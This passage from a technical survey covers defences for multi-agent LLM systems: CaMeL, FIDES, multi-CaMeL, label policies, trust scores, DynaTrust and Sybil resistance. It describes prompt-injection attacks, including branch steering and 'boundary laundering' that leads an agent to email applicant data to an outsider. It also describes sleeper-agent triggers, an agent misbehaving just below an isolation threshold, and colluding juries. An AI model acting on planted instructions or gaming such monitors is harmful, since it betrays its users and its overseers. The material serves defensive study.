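CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose the broker asks it to get a freight quote and book the delivery if the price is under €500:

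1. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that requests a quote, extracts the price, compares it with €500, and then books or stops.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, contacts the carrier and stores the reply in a variable. The planning model never sees the reply.
3. The quarantined model extracts the price from it.
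4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from and checks the operator's policy before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the carrier's reply cannot add a payment or an email, because the program contains no such step. It could still make the quarantined model return a false price, and the agent would then book a delivery it should have rejected. Researchers call this branch steering. CaMeL's main drawback is that the planning model has to write a program that covers every situation in advance. If the carrier asks for the pallet's weight, a program with no step for that question will fail.

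FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares its labels with those of the text the planning model has already seen. It shows the model any parts that are no more restricted and replaces the rest with variable names.
2. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents.
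3. If it needs a fact from the variable, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
4. It can also open the variable and read everything, but its whole context then becomes untrusted.
5. The software checks the labels against the policy before each tool call.

For the freight booking, the planning model could receive only a yes or no answer to whether the quote is under €500. The carrier might manipulate the answer, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction to pay someone else, so an operator could decide that it is safe enough to use for a booking.

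### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They left out the restriction to fixed answer forms because they considered it unnecessary for most of the tasks. These are the completion rates with GPT-4o when there were no attacks:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with labels and rules |
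|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Mean of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

In the attack tests, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. With the rules in force, none succeeded against any agent tested. The labels and rules therefore provided the security, and FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because many travel tools could run on untrusted data anyway, so hiding that data only made the work harder.

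The count of zero depends on two choices by Costa and colleagues. They inspected the runs by hand and excluded some that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. They also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A real operator does not know where the next attack will appear and would have to distrust more fields, which would probably block more legitimate work.

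CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are broadly similar, but accounts of its effect on task performance differ. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that it stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write that defences of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES, lose up to 30% of task completion.

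Scores for completing tasks during an attack need particularly careful interpretation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's details, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not complete the task.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair to label-based defences. Companies usually require a person to approve an unprotected agent's risky actions, such as payments, but benchmarks do not count those approvals as a drawback. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action does not clearly comply with the policy. In their tests, even basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

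The Prudentia agent adds two features to FIDES. It tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once rather than approve each action based on it. For example, if a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia.

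These tests contained no attacks and assumed that people would approve the actions in every successful run. Careless endorsement could be dangerous, because a person who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction removes the protection from every action that follows from that email.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked them to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction.

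The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the planted text in variables and followed their original plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats incoming messages as requests from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it crossed from one agent to another.

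They also prove that this problem affects any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can include one tool's result in a request to another agent. In any such hierarchy, some user request will allow untrusted data to determine an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. A freight request might contain the instruction "Quote for one pallet to the address provided", with the address in a variable. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction depends on a tool's output, and sends the variables with their labels.

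On MultiAgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it.

The defences reduced the number of completed tasks. On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, separate CaMeL agents lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent fixed its plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the program that called it continued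 without detecting the mismatch.

The proof that multi-CaMeL works assumes that its interpreter tracks all dependencies, but the current version misses some. If a program sets a value to 1 or 0 depending on untrusted text, the interpreter may still treat that value as trusted. The experiments tested only whether attackers could change the agents' plans and included no confidentiality policies.

### What a firm can enforce alone

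In the tests of multi-CaMeL, all the agents ran the same interpreter. The manufacturer cannot make the broker run it. If the broker's software pastes the variables into its model's instructions, the separation has no effect at the broker, even if the manufacturer's message was perfectly labelled.

The manufacturer can still protect its own agents from planted instructions by having its software mark everything from the broker as untrusted on arrival, whatever label the broker gave it. This doesn't require the broker's cooperation, although a strict policy will block some useful actions.

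Confidentiality is harder because the data leave the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can check a label before it sends its factory address to the broker, but afterwards a label that reads "broker and carrier only" works only if the broker's software enforces it. The contract could require this, and hardware attestation could provide evidence that the agreed software ran. Without such evidence, the manufacturer should send only data whose disclosure it could tolerate. Even an honest broker may lose track of the restriction, because summaries and stored memories can omit the origin and purpose of data, as Yang and colleagues point out.

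### Two permitted answers that reveal one salary

Labels can fail even when every firm enforces them, as in the salary example from Ko and colleagues. A company forbids its agents to reveal individual salaries but allows them to give out statistics. Suppose the payroll agent tells an outside contractor that the highest salary in a department of 12 is €142,000, and the human resources agent names Dr Meyer as the department's highest-paid person. Neither statement alone links a person to a salary, but together they reveal that Dr Meyer earns €142,000.

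The label rule does not prevent this, because the contractor is allowed to read both answers and so is in the intersection of their reader lists. The rule assumes that a combination is no more sensitive than its most sensitive part, which is false here. Ko and colleagues note that access controls on the salary table and filters that check one message at a time would also miss the leak.

To detect it, the human resources agent would need to know what the contractor had already learned from payroll. There are several ways to share this context, each with a cost to privacy:

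| What the agents share | Can they detect the leak? | What becomes less private |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Nothing further |
| Who asked which question | Yes, if both agents describe questions consistently | The contractor's interests |
| Questions and answers | Yes | The salary, which the human resources agent may have no right to see |
| Everything, with a central monitor | Yes, and more complicated combinations too | All the answers, which are now in one place |

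For this example, sharing the questions is the best compromise. The human resources agent doesn't need to learn the amount to see that a name would complete the earlier answer. But this does not work for every combination, because some numbers identify a person only when they have particular values, and an agent would need the answers to recognise the danger. Stricter checks would also block harmless questions more often, such as one from a colleague who only wants to know who leads the department.

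These choices become harder when the agents belong to different firms. Suppose the broker tells a competitor its total price for a delivery, and the carrier tells the same competitor its freight charge. The competitor can subtract the freight charge from the total to get the broker's price for the parts. The broker and the carrier could prevent this by comparing the enquiries they receive, but each would then reveal its customers' interests to the other.

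The evidence on such leaks is thin, since the salary case is only an illustration. Yang and colleagues cite later work showing that partial views that are acceptable on their own can reveal protected information when someone combines them, but they find that researchers have paid little attention to enforcing restrictions against this kind of inference. Neither paper gives a leakage rate that a firm could use to decide whether to share its logs.

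### The trust-authorisation mismatch

*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to a single cause, which is that an agent's permissions usually stay the same throughout a task while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. For example, an agent that has just read a malicious web page can still make the same payments as before.

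They divide an agent's work into *belief* (its picture of the situation), *intention* (its plan) and *permission* (what the system allows). Their proposed test for an action is

T_B × T_I / R_P ≥ θ

T_B is the trust in the agent's information, T_I is the trust in its plan, R_P is the risk of the action, and θ is a safety threshold. The agent acts freely above a high threshold and asks a person between a low and a high threshold. The system refuses below the low threshold.

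Suppose the broker sets the thresholds at 1 and 1.5 and gives a booking a risk of 0.5. If T_B and T_I are both 0.9, the ratio is 1.62 and the agent can book. If it then reads an unverified message and T_B falls to 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.08 and the agent has to ask.

Least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the access it needs, already covers much of this, but operators often apply it once, when they set up an agent. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with a fixed permission to read email, which allows it to summarise meeting notes but also to collect password-reset links. They identify a real weakness in how operators use least privilege, but their remedy of reducing permissions after an agent reads untrusted data is not new. FIDES already does this with labels.

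The graded score is the new element, but someone has to assign numbers to trust and risk, and an attacker could write a message that looks credible enough to earn a high score. A label based on the message's source would stay the same no matter how convincing the text was.

Shi and colleagues also claim to prove that predefined permissions must fail, but their argument shows only that nobody can predict every agent's attempts. Permissions, like the monitor on payments, do not depend on such predictions. Shi and colleagues imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the system's files if that program ever stops. A checker that could always predict whether the agent would try to delete the files could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

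## Updating trust in an agent from observed results

A trust score estimates how likely an agent is to perform well, and the firm that keeps the score revises it as results come in. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes trust as a belief that another party will do what it promised even when it could gain by doing otherwise. The paper separates this belief from the rules that restrict what the party can do. A perfect delivery record would not give the broker's agent the right to spend more than its €4,000 grant, and a valid grant is no evidence that the parts will arrive on time.

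### What a score can change

A score has an effect only if some other rule uses it. The manufacturer could use the broker's score in four ways:

- Routing: the buying agent sends each order to the highest-scoring broker that has permission to take it.
- Voting weight: when several agents estimate a delivery date, the estimates of the more reliable ones count for more.
- Spending limits: orders stay below €1,000 until the score reaches 0.7. Such a limit can reduce what a grant allows but never raise it.
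- Frequency of checks: the manufacturer inspects an order if the expected loss is greater than the cost of inspection.

Suppose a wrong order costs €500 and an inspection that would reveal it costs €40. At a score of 0.86, the expected loss is 0.14 × €500 = €70, so the inspection is worthwhile. At 0.95, the expected loss is €25, and the manufacturer can skip the inspection.

Some language models reduce their checks in a similar way without a formula. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to work out another agent's part for itself. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the same model, and the fourth followed a script.

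When the scripted agent was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game with memory of earlier games and 4.9 without it. Memory reduced GPT-5.1's checks from 2.8 to 0.4, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 6.2 to 5.7. The model that never learned to check less did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for not submitting a password. This result depends on the size of the game's penalty for delay, and Chen ran only five series of games per model with the agent that was always right.

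### The Beta update

Suppose each of the broker's deliveries succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. Before seeing any results, the manufacturer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A particular sequence of s good and f bad deliveries has the probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. By Bayes' rule, the manufacturer multiplies its prior by this expression. The prior is constant, so the updated belief about p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. This is a Beta distribution with parameters α = s + 1 and β = f + 1, and its mean is the trust score:

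T = α / (α + β) = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

After 18 good deliveries and 2 bad ones, the score is 19/22, or about 0.86. Each good delivery adds 1 to α and each bad one adds 1 to β, so the manufacturer only has to store two numbers.

Many systems penalise failures more heavily than they reward successes. If each failure counts five times, β becomes 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and the score drops to 19/30, or about 0.63. This makes sense if a failed order costs far more than a successful one earns. However, the score then no longer estimates the success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will settle at about 0.64. The inspection rule above needs an actual probability, so it would give wrong answers with such a score.

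The score also hides how much evidence is behind it:

| Record | Score | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deliveries | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 7 good, 0 bad | 0.89 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |

A newcomer with seven perfect deliveries has a higher score than the broker, but its range extends lower. A cautious buyer can rank agents by the lower end of their ranges. Newcomers would then never win an order, because their lower end starts at 0.03. The manufacturer therefore also has to set aside some small orders to try them out.

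### Forgetting old results

The score described so far counts a delivery from two years ago as much as yesterday's. To give recent results more weight, the manufacturer can multiply both totals of past results by a factor such as 0.9 before adding each new one. A result from *k* deliveries ago then has a weight of 0.9ᵏ. The broker's score falls to 0.73 if its two bad deliveries were the latest of the 20, and is 0.88 if they were the first two.

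Forgetting limits how certain the score can become. The weights can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 deliveries, so even after a thousand deliveries the score is about as uncertain as one based on ten.

Another method reduces the score itself as time passes. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) multiplies it by e^(−0.01t) after *t* days without an update, so it halves about every 69 days. This rule is for agents' skill packages, which become riskier if nobody patches their flaws. It suits a delivery record less well, because if the broker received no orders for 69 days, its score would fall from 0.86 to 0.43, below a newcomer's 0.5. Halving the counts instead would leave nine good deliveries and one bad, for a score of 10/12, or 0.83. The range around the score would widen, as it should when recent evidence is lacking.

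### EigenTrust and reports from others

A firm that has never dealt with an agent can ask firms that have. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from agents that are themselves well trusted:

1. Each agent *i* subtracts its bad dealings with agent *j* from its good ones. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
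2. Agent *i* divides each result by its total for all partners. This gives shares cᵢⱼ that add up to 1, so an agent can't gain influence by reporting larger numbers.
3. To estimate its trust in a stranger *k*, agent *i* adds up its partners' opinions, weighted by its trust in each partner: Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ.
4. The network repeats this step to take in the opinions of partners' partners, and so on, until the scores stop changing.

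Suppose the manufacturer has a net 15 good dealings with the carrier and 5 with a wholesaler. Their shares of the manufacturer's trust are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the carrier places 40% of its trust in a new broker and the wholesaler places 80% of its own in the same broker, the manufacturer's estimate of trust in the broker is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.50.

The full calculation can be written as

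t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where *t* is the list of scores, C is the table of shares, and *p* divides a fixed portion *a* of the trust among agents chosen in advance. That portion limits the influence of groups that only praise each other, including groups of false identities that one party has created (a Sybil attack). Whatever scores the network starts with, it ends with the same ones.

Each score is a share of the network's total trust, so an agent's score can fall simply because more agents have joined. The new broker's score of 0.50 does not mean that half of its orders succeed. The first step also gives zero to both strangers and agents with bad records, which removes the difference between them. The three firms would also face a privacy problem, because the carrier would have to reveal who its partners are and how well they perform.

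*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes spreading reputation among language-model agents in the style of EigenTrust, but supports the proposal with economic arguments and no experiments.

### DynaTrust

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply a Beta update to "sleeper agents", which behave well until a particular trigger appears. DynaTrust works as follows:

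1. A small language model, the fast auditor, reads every instruction that one agent sends to another. It lets an instruction through if it is confident that the instruction is harmless.
2. A jury examines the others. The system picks agents with high trust scores and roles related to the subject. Each juror estimates the risk and its own confidence, and a risk above 0.85 counts as a vote against the instruction.
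3. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its confidence, and decides whether to block the instruction.
4. It then updates the sender's score. A safe verdict adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ωΨ to β. The weight ω is larger for sensitive tasks such as writing code, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1.
5. If the sender's score drops below 0.3, the system cuts all its connections. A replica with the same role but an empty memory takes its place.

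Agents start with a score of 1.0, so a new agent is fully trusted until it fails an audit. This is convenient when one operator has set up all the agents, but it would be a poor choice for agents from unknown operators.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks with four multi-agent frameworks and five models. There were five ordinary tasks for every harmful one, and some of the coding agents injected harmful text when triggered. DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of the attacks, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the agents completed 84.9% of their ordinary work, compared with 85.4% without a defence. A stricter system that isolated agents after one failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced completed work to 66.5%. The abstract gives the improvement over AgentShield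 as 41.7%, but the results show a gap of 43.7 percentage points.

They also tested the parts separately. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, the results were:

| Version | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fast auditor only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| DynaTrust without updated trust scores | 80% | 7% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2% |

Updating the scores therefore helped on both measures, though combining the other parts produced most of the gain in blocked attacks.

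Isolation can be slow. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the attacker's score did not fall below the threshold until turn 69, although the jury could block individual instructions before then. An agent can also misbehave at a steady rate without being isolated. With a penalty of five and equal weights, it could fail 31% of its audits indefinitely and its score would settle just above the threshold of 0.3.

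Replacing the agent fixes the problem only if the fault lies in its memory. If the model itself contained a hidden trigger, the replica would contain it too. The experiments did not cover this case because they simulated the sleeper agents. The manufacturer also could not replace the broker's agent or read what that agent sends to the carrier. It could only lower the broker's score and send orders elsewhere.

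### Weighting agents' answers by their records

Trust scores can also limit how far one agent sways a group. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with 100 questions on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. One agent in each group argued for a wrong answer and never gave in.

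The honest agents' opinions closely followed a formula from social science, in which each new opinion is a weighted average of an agent's starting belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Under this formula, the attacker has more influence when honest agents give its opinion more weight. For example, in a group of six agents that all talk to each other, the honest agents might end up giving 20% of the weight to their own starting beliefs and 80% to their peers. If each honest agent gives the attacker 20% of that 80%, the attacker determines 54% of the group's final average opinion. If each gives it 10%, this falls to 40%.

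To set the weights, the owner of the system scored the agents' first answers on questions with known solutions. It wrote each agent's weight next to its messages and told the others to follow the weighted vote. Abedini and colleagues compared three methods:

- *Warm-up*: the owner sets each weight to the square of the agent's accuracy on ten preliminary questions and then leaves it alone. An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 0.64.
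- *Random updates*: every weight starts at 0.5, and the owner revises it after a random 20% of the questions.
- *Combined*: the owner sets the weights in a warm-up and then revises them on the same random schedule.

The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions they all answered correctly when there was no attacker. In the last two columns, the attacker gave correct answers during the warm-up.

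| Model | No weights | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker prepared | Combined, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The weights usually helped against an attacker that was wrong from the start, with one exception, for MiniMax-M2.5. Against the prepared attacker, fixed weights were much worse than none, because the honest agents had instructions to follow the agent with the best record. Continuing to update the weights undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no weights. This test is a worst case because the attacker knew exactly which questions were in the warm-up.

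In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) have a model assess its peers without a numerical score. In the first stage, the model reads only four peers' answers to five earlier questions, without the correct solutions, and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it receives the new question, the peers' new answers and its own earlier assessment. The stages are separate because models that saw everything at once tended to ignore the earlier answers.

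In the hardest version, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers based on small errors. On 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% alone, 84.4% with the peers' current answers and 97.8% with the two-stage method. GPT-5-mini scored 80.0%, 84.4% and 87.8% in the same three conditions. When the peers were four ordinary models of varying quality, the gains were smaller and some scores fell. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 87.8% alone and 85.6% with the two-stage method, a difference of two questions.

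### Deciding whether a result was good

Every method so far needs someone to decide whether an agent did well. Abedini and colleagues could look up the answers, but the manufacturer usually has to judge the agent's work, and it may have to wait before it can.

If the broker supplies parts that fail after six months and the manufacturer orders twice a week, the manufacturer will place about 50 more orders before the first failure affects the broker's score. It can keep separate scores for punctuality and durability, and treat recent orders as undecided in the durability score. A late delivery is also rarely a complete failure. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest treating success as a matter of degree, so that a slight delay counts as poor cooperation rather than no cooperation. For a pallet that arrives four days late, the manufacturer might add 0.6 to the good count and 0.4 to the bad count,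 but it has to choose those numbers itself.

Some results are never confirmed as right or wrong. If the broker's agent says that no carrier would deliver for less than €450, the manufacturer has no easy way to check. Mittal calls an answer that is fluent, well formed and false "confident-wrong", and notes that it causes no error message or delay to alert the caller. One remedy is to send the agent test tasks with known answers, but these take a lot of work to design, and the agent may recognise them. The manufacturer must also avoid counting unchecked results as successes. If it checks 20 of 100 orders and finds 18 good and 2 bad, the score is 0.86. If it records the other 80 as good, the score rises to 99/102, or 0.97, without any new evidence.

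If a language model judges the results, its errors go straight into the score. Suppose a judge misses 59% of failures and wrongly condemns 15% of successes, which were the average error rates of DynaTrust's jury on its own. The score would then settle at these values:

| True success rate | Long-run score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.77 |

A large difference in quality almost disappears from the scores, and more results from the same judge would not reveal it. The manufacturer could correct the scores if it knew the judge's error rates, but it would need a sample of reliably judged orders to measure them. In DynaTrust, mistakes can also affect later judgments, because past verdicts determine each juror's weight. The DynaTrust paper acknowledges that a group of malicious agents could dominate the jury in one subject and support each other.

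Finally, several agents may share responsibility for one result. Mittal gives the example of three agents in a chain that are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. A customer that blames every failure on the first agent will score it at about 61%, although its own work is right 85% of the time. Dividing the blame equally would still penalise agents that did nothing wrong, and dividing it accurately would require knowing which agent caused each failure.

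Chen's experiment suggests that language models respond differently when an agent fails. After one failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the agent responsible, up from 7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the agent responsible after two failures in a row, compared with 24% after two failures far apart. A plain Beta update would give the same score in both cases, so a firm that lets a model decide which agents to trust may get different behaviour from one that calculates a score.

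### When the operator changes the agent

A track record applies to the model, instructions and tools that produced it. If the broker changes any of them, its 18 good deliveries may be weak evidence of how the next one will go.

*The Moving Target* (2026) compared the trustworthiness test scores of successive releases of open-source chat models. In five cases where the model's size stayed the same, the score changed by an average of 7.68 percentage points, about 3.5 times the average change in the study's reference comparison. The sample is small, and the figure measures the size of the change, not its direction. The study recommends publishing each score with the exact model version and test date, and retesting after a significant release rather than at fixed intervals.

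An outdated record can make an agent much less accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this by reversing the peers' behaviour after the five earlier questions, so that the reliable peer was now wrong and a previously unreliable one was right. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7% in a version of the method that summarised the history without naming a best peer. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, probably because it relied more on its own checks. Zhou and colleagues leave methods for handling such changes to future work.

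Mittal proposes that a new version should cancel all earlier evidence and require new tests. Claims about an agent's abilities would also expire, for example after 30 days, even if nobody had announced a change. A milder rule would keep part of the old record. The table applies both rules to the broker's 18 good and 2 bad deliveries:

| Rule after the change | Score at once | After 3 good deliveries | After 3 bad deliveries |
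|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full record | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Keep a quarter of each count | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Delete the record | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Keeping a quarter preserves some credit for past work but lets the score fall quickly if the new version is bad. The right fraction depends on how similar the versions are, and nobody has measured this for changes to an agent's instructions or tools. Correcting one sentence in the instructions probably matters less than changing the model, but adding a short instruction to price every order just under the customer's limit could matter more.

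All these rules depend on the manufacturer finding out about the change. The broker has a reason to keep quiet if announcing a change would erase a good score, and a reason to announce a trivial change if that would erase a bad one. Attestation or replay could reveal some unannounced changes. The manufacturer could also keep a separate record for each version of the agent and another for the broker as a firm. A new version would then start with a score based on how the broker's earlier versions performed, and changing the model would not erase the firm's history.

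## How trust scores are manipulated

A high trust score brings an agent more orders and larger spending limits, so its operator has a reason to raise the score without doing better work. An agent can also earn a good score honestly and then exploit it.

### Sybil attacks

Suppose a dishonest broker that has never delivered anything mounts a Sybil attack by registering 40 fake buying agents, each of which reports one good delivery. Under the Beta formula, the broker's score rises from 0.5 to 41/42, or about 0.98. The honest broker, with 18 good deliveries out of 20, scores only 0.86.

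Giving more weight to well-rated reviewers is not enough, because the 40 agents can also praise each other. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged. Such a function depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and gives no agent special status in advance.

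Such a function fails because an attacker can create a fake counterpart for every agent in the network and copy every rating into the fake network. The fake network then has the same pattern as the real one, so the function must give the counterpart of the best-rated agent the same score as the original. The attacker controls that counterpart, and no honest agent ever rated it.

The theorem assumes a fixed set of ratings and an attacker who can create identities and ratings freely. Under these conditions, no public score in a network open to any agent can be Sybil-proof if it treats all agents alike and depends on ratings alone. The calculation has to start from specific agents. EigenTrust can use a few agents chosen in advance, and the manufacturer can use its own partners. Starting from specific agents is necessary but not sufficient for a Sybil-proof score, and Cheng and Friedman give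 further conditions for functions that pass trust along paths between agents.

One such method, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), treats trust as a limited flow. It is a payment protocol for agent markets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The protocol gives every link between two agents a capacity, measured in money. A payment goes through only if paths from buyer to seller have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer reports the result. A good report releases the capacity, while a bad one uses it up permanently.

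Suppose honest firms have extended a total of €2,000 of trust to agents that an attacker controls. The attacker can create 10,000 fake (Sybil) identities behind those agents, but every path to them still crosses the same links, so the honest firms never have more than €2,000 at risk. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, as the proof predicts. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* describes SumUp, an earlier system by Tran, Min and colleagues that uses the same idea to limit fake votes.

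Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage, because even an excellent broker with no links to the manufacturer's partners looks just like one of the attacker's identities. *AgentValve* lets such a broker buy a first link from one of several "TrustRoots", which the design assumes to be honest.

### Whitewashing and the price of distrusting newcomers

Whitewashing means leaving a bad record behind by returning under a new identity. A broker with 2 good deliveries and 8 bad ones has a score of 3/12, or 0.25. If it registers again, it starts at 0.5. Treating newcomers no better than agents with bad records would remove this advantage, but it would also penalise the majority of newcomers, who have done nothing wrong.

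Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the resulting loss in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If both cheat, each earns nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can see every identity's full history, but anyone can take a new identity for free. Players occasionally cheat by mistake.

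When identities are permanent, players can punish whoever cheated in the last round, and almost everyone cooperates. This fails when new identities are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. If players instead threatened to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A convention that does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. A player who cheats and starts again as a newcomer then loses more than they gained by cheating.

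Under this convention, the average score per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), instead of 1. The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) and 14% if they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare, no other stable convention does significantly better.

So an open network with free identities can have a good deal of cooperation, but newcomers have to give something up for it. The loss is greater in networks where agents come and go quickly. In the model, it is more efficient for the manufacturer to ask a new broker for a concession, such as a lower price, than to start it on tiny orders, because a discount benefits the manufacturer while a tiny order wastes an opportunity for both. However, the model deals only with willingness to cooperate, and the manufacturer may also want small trial orders to find out whether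 the broker is competent. The manufacturer also lacks the complete and accurate history that the model assumes.

### False ratings

Real firms can submit false ratings, as can Sybil identities. If a competitor files 20 false complaints against the honest broker, the broker's record becomes 18 good and 22 bad, and its score drops from 0.86 to 0.45. Fear of retaliation also distorts ratings. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users expected to receive it in return.

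How much damage one false rating does depends on how the system combines ratings. ERC-8004, a set of public registries for agents on several blockchains, provides a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an average from *m* to a target τ when there are already *n* ratings, an attacker needs a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) show that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent in their data to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still submit many ratings of 100. A median is safer because the attacker has to control about half of the ratings to set it freely. But if most agents have only two or three ratings, the attacker needs only a few to do this.

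A system can also accept ratings only from customers who can prove they paid. This would stop the competitor from complaining about orders it never placed, but a broker could still fund its own fake customers, because their payments return to the broker and it loses only the transaction fee. The proof also reveals who bought from whom.

In *AgentValve*, a false complaint uses up trust between honest agents. An attacker first has to buy something from an honest seller and report a good result, which makes the attack expensive but doesn't prevent it. If paths can have at most four links, every €100 the attacker spends this way lets it destroy up to €300 of trust capacity between honest agents.

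### Fifty good orders and one large default

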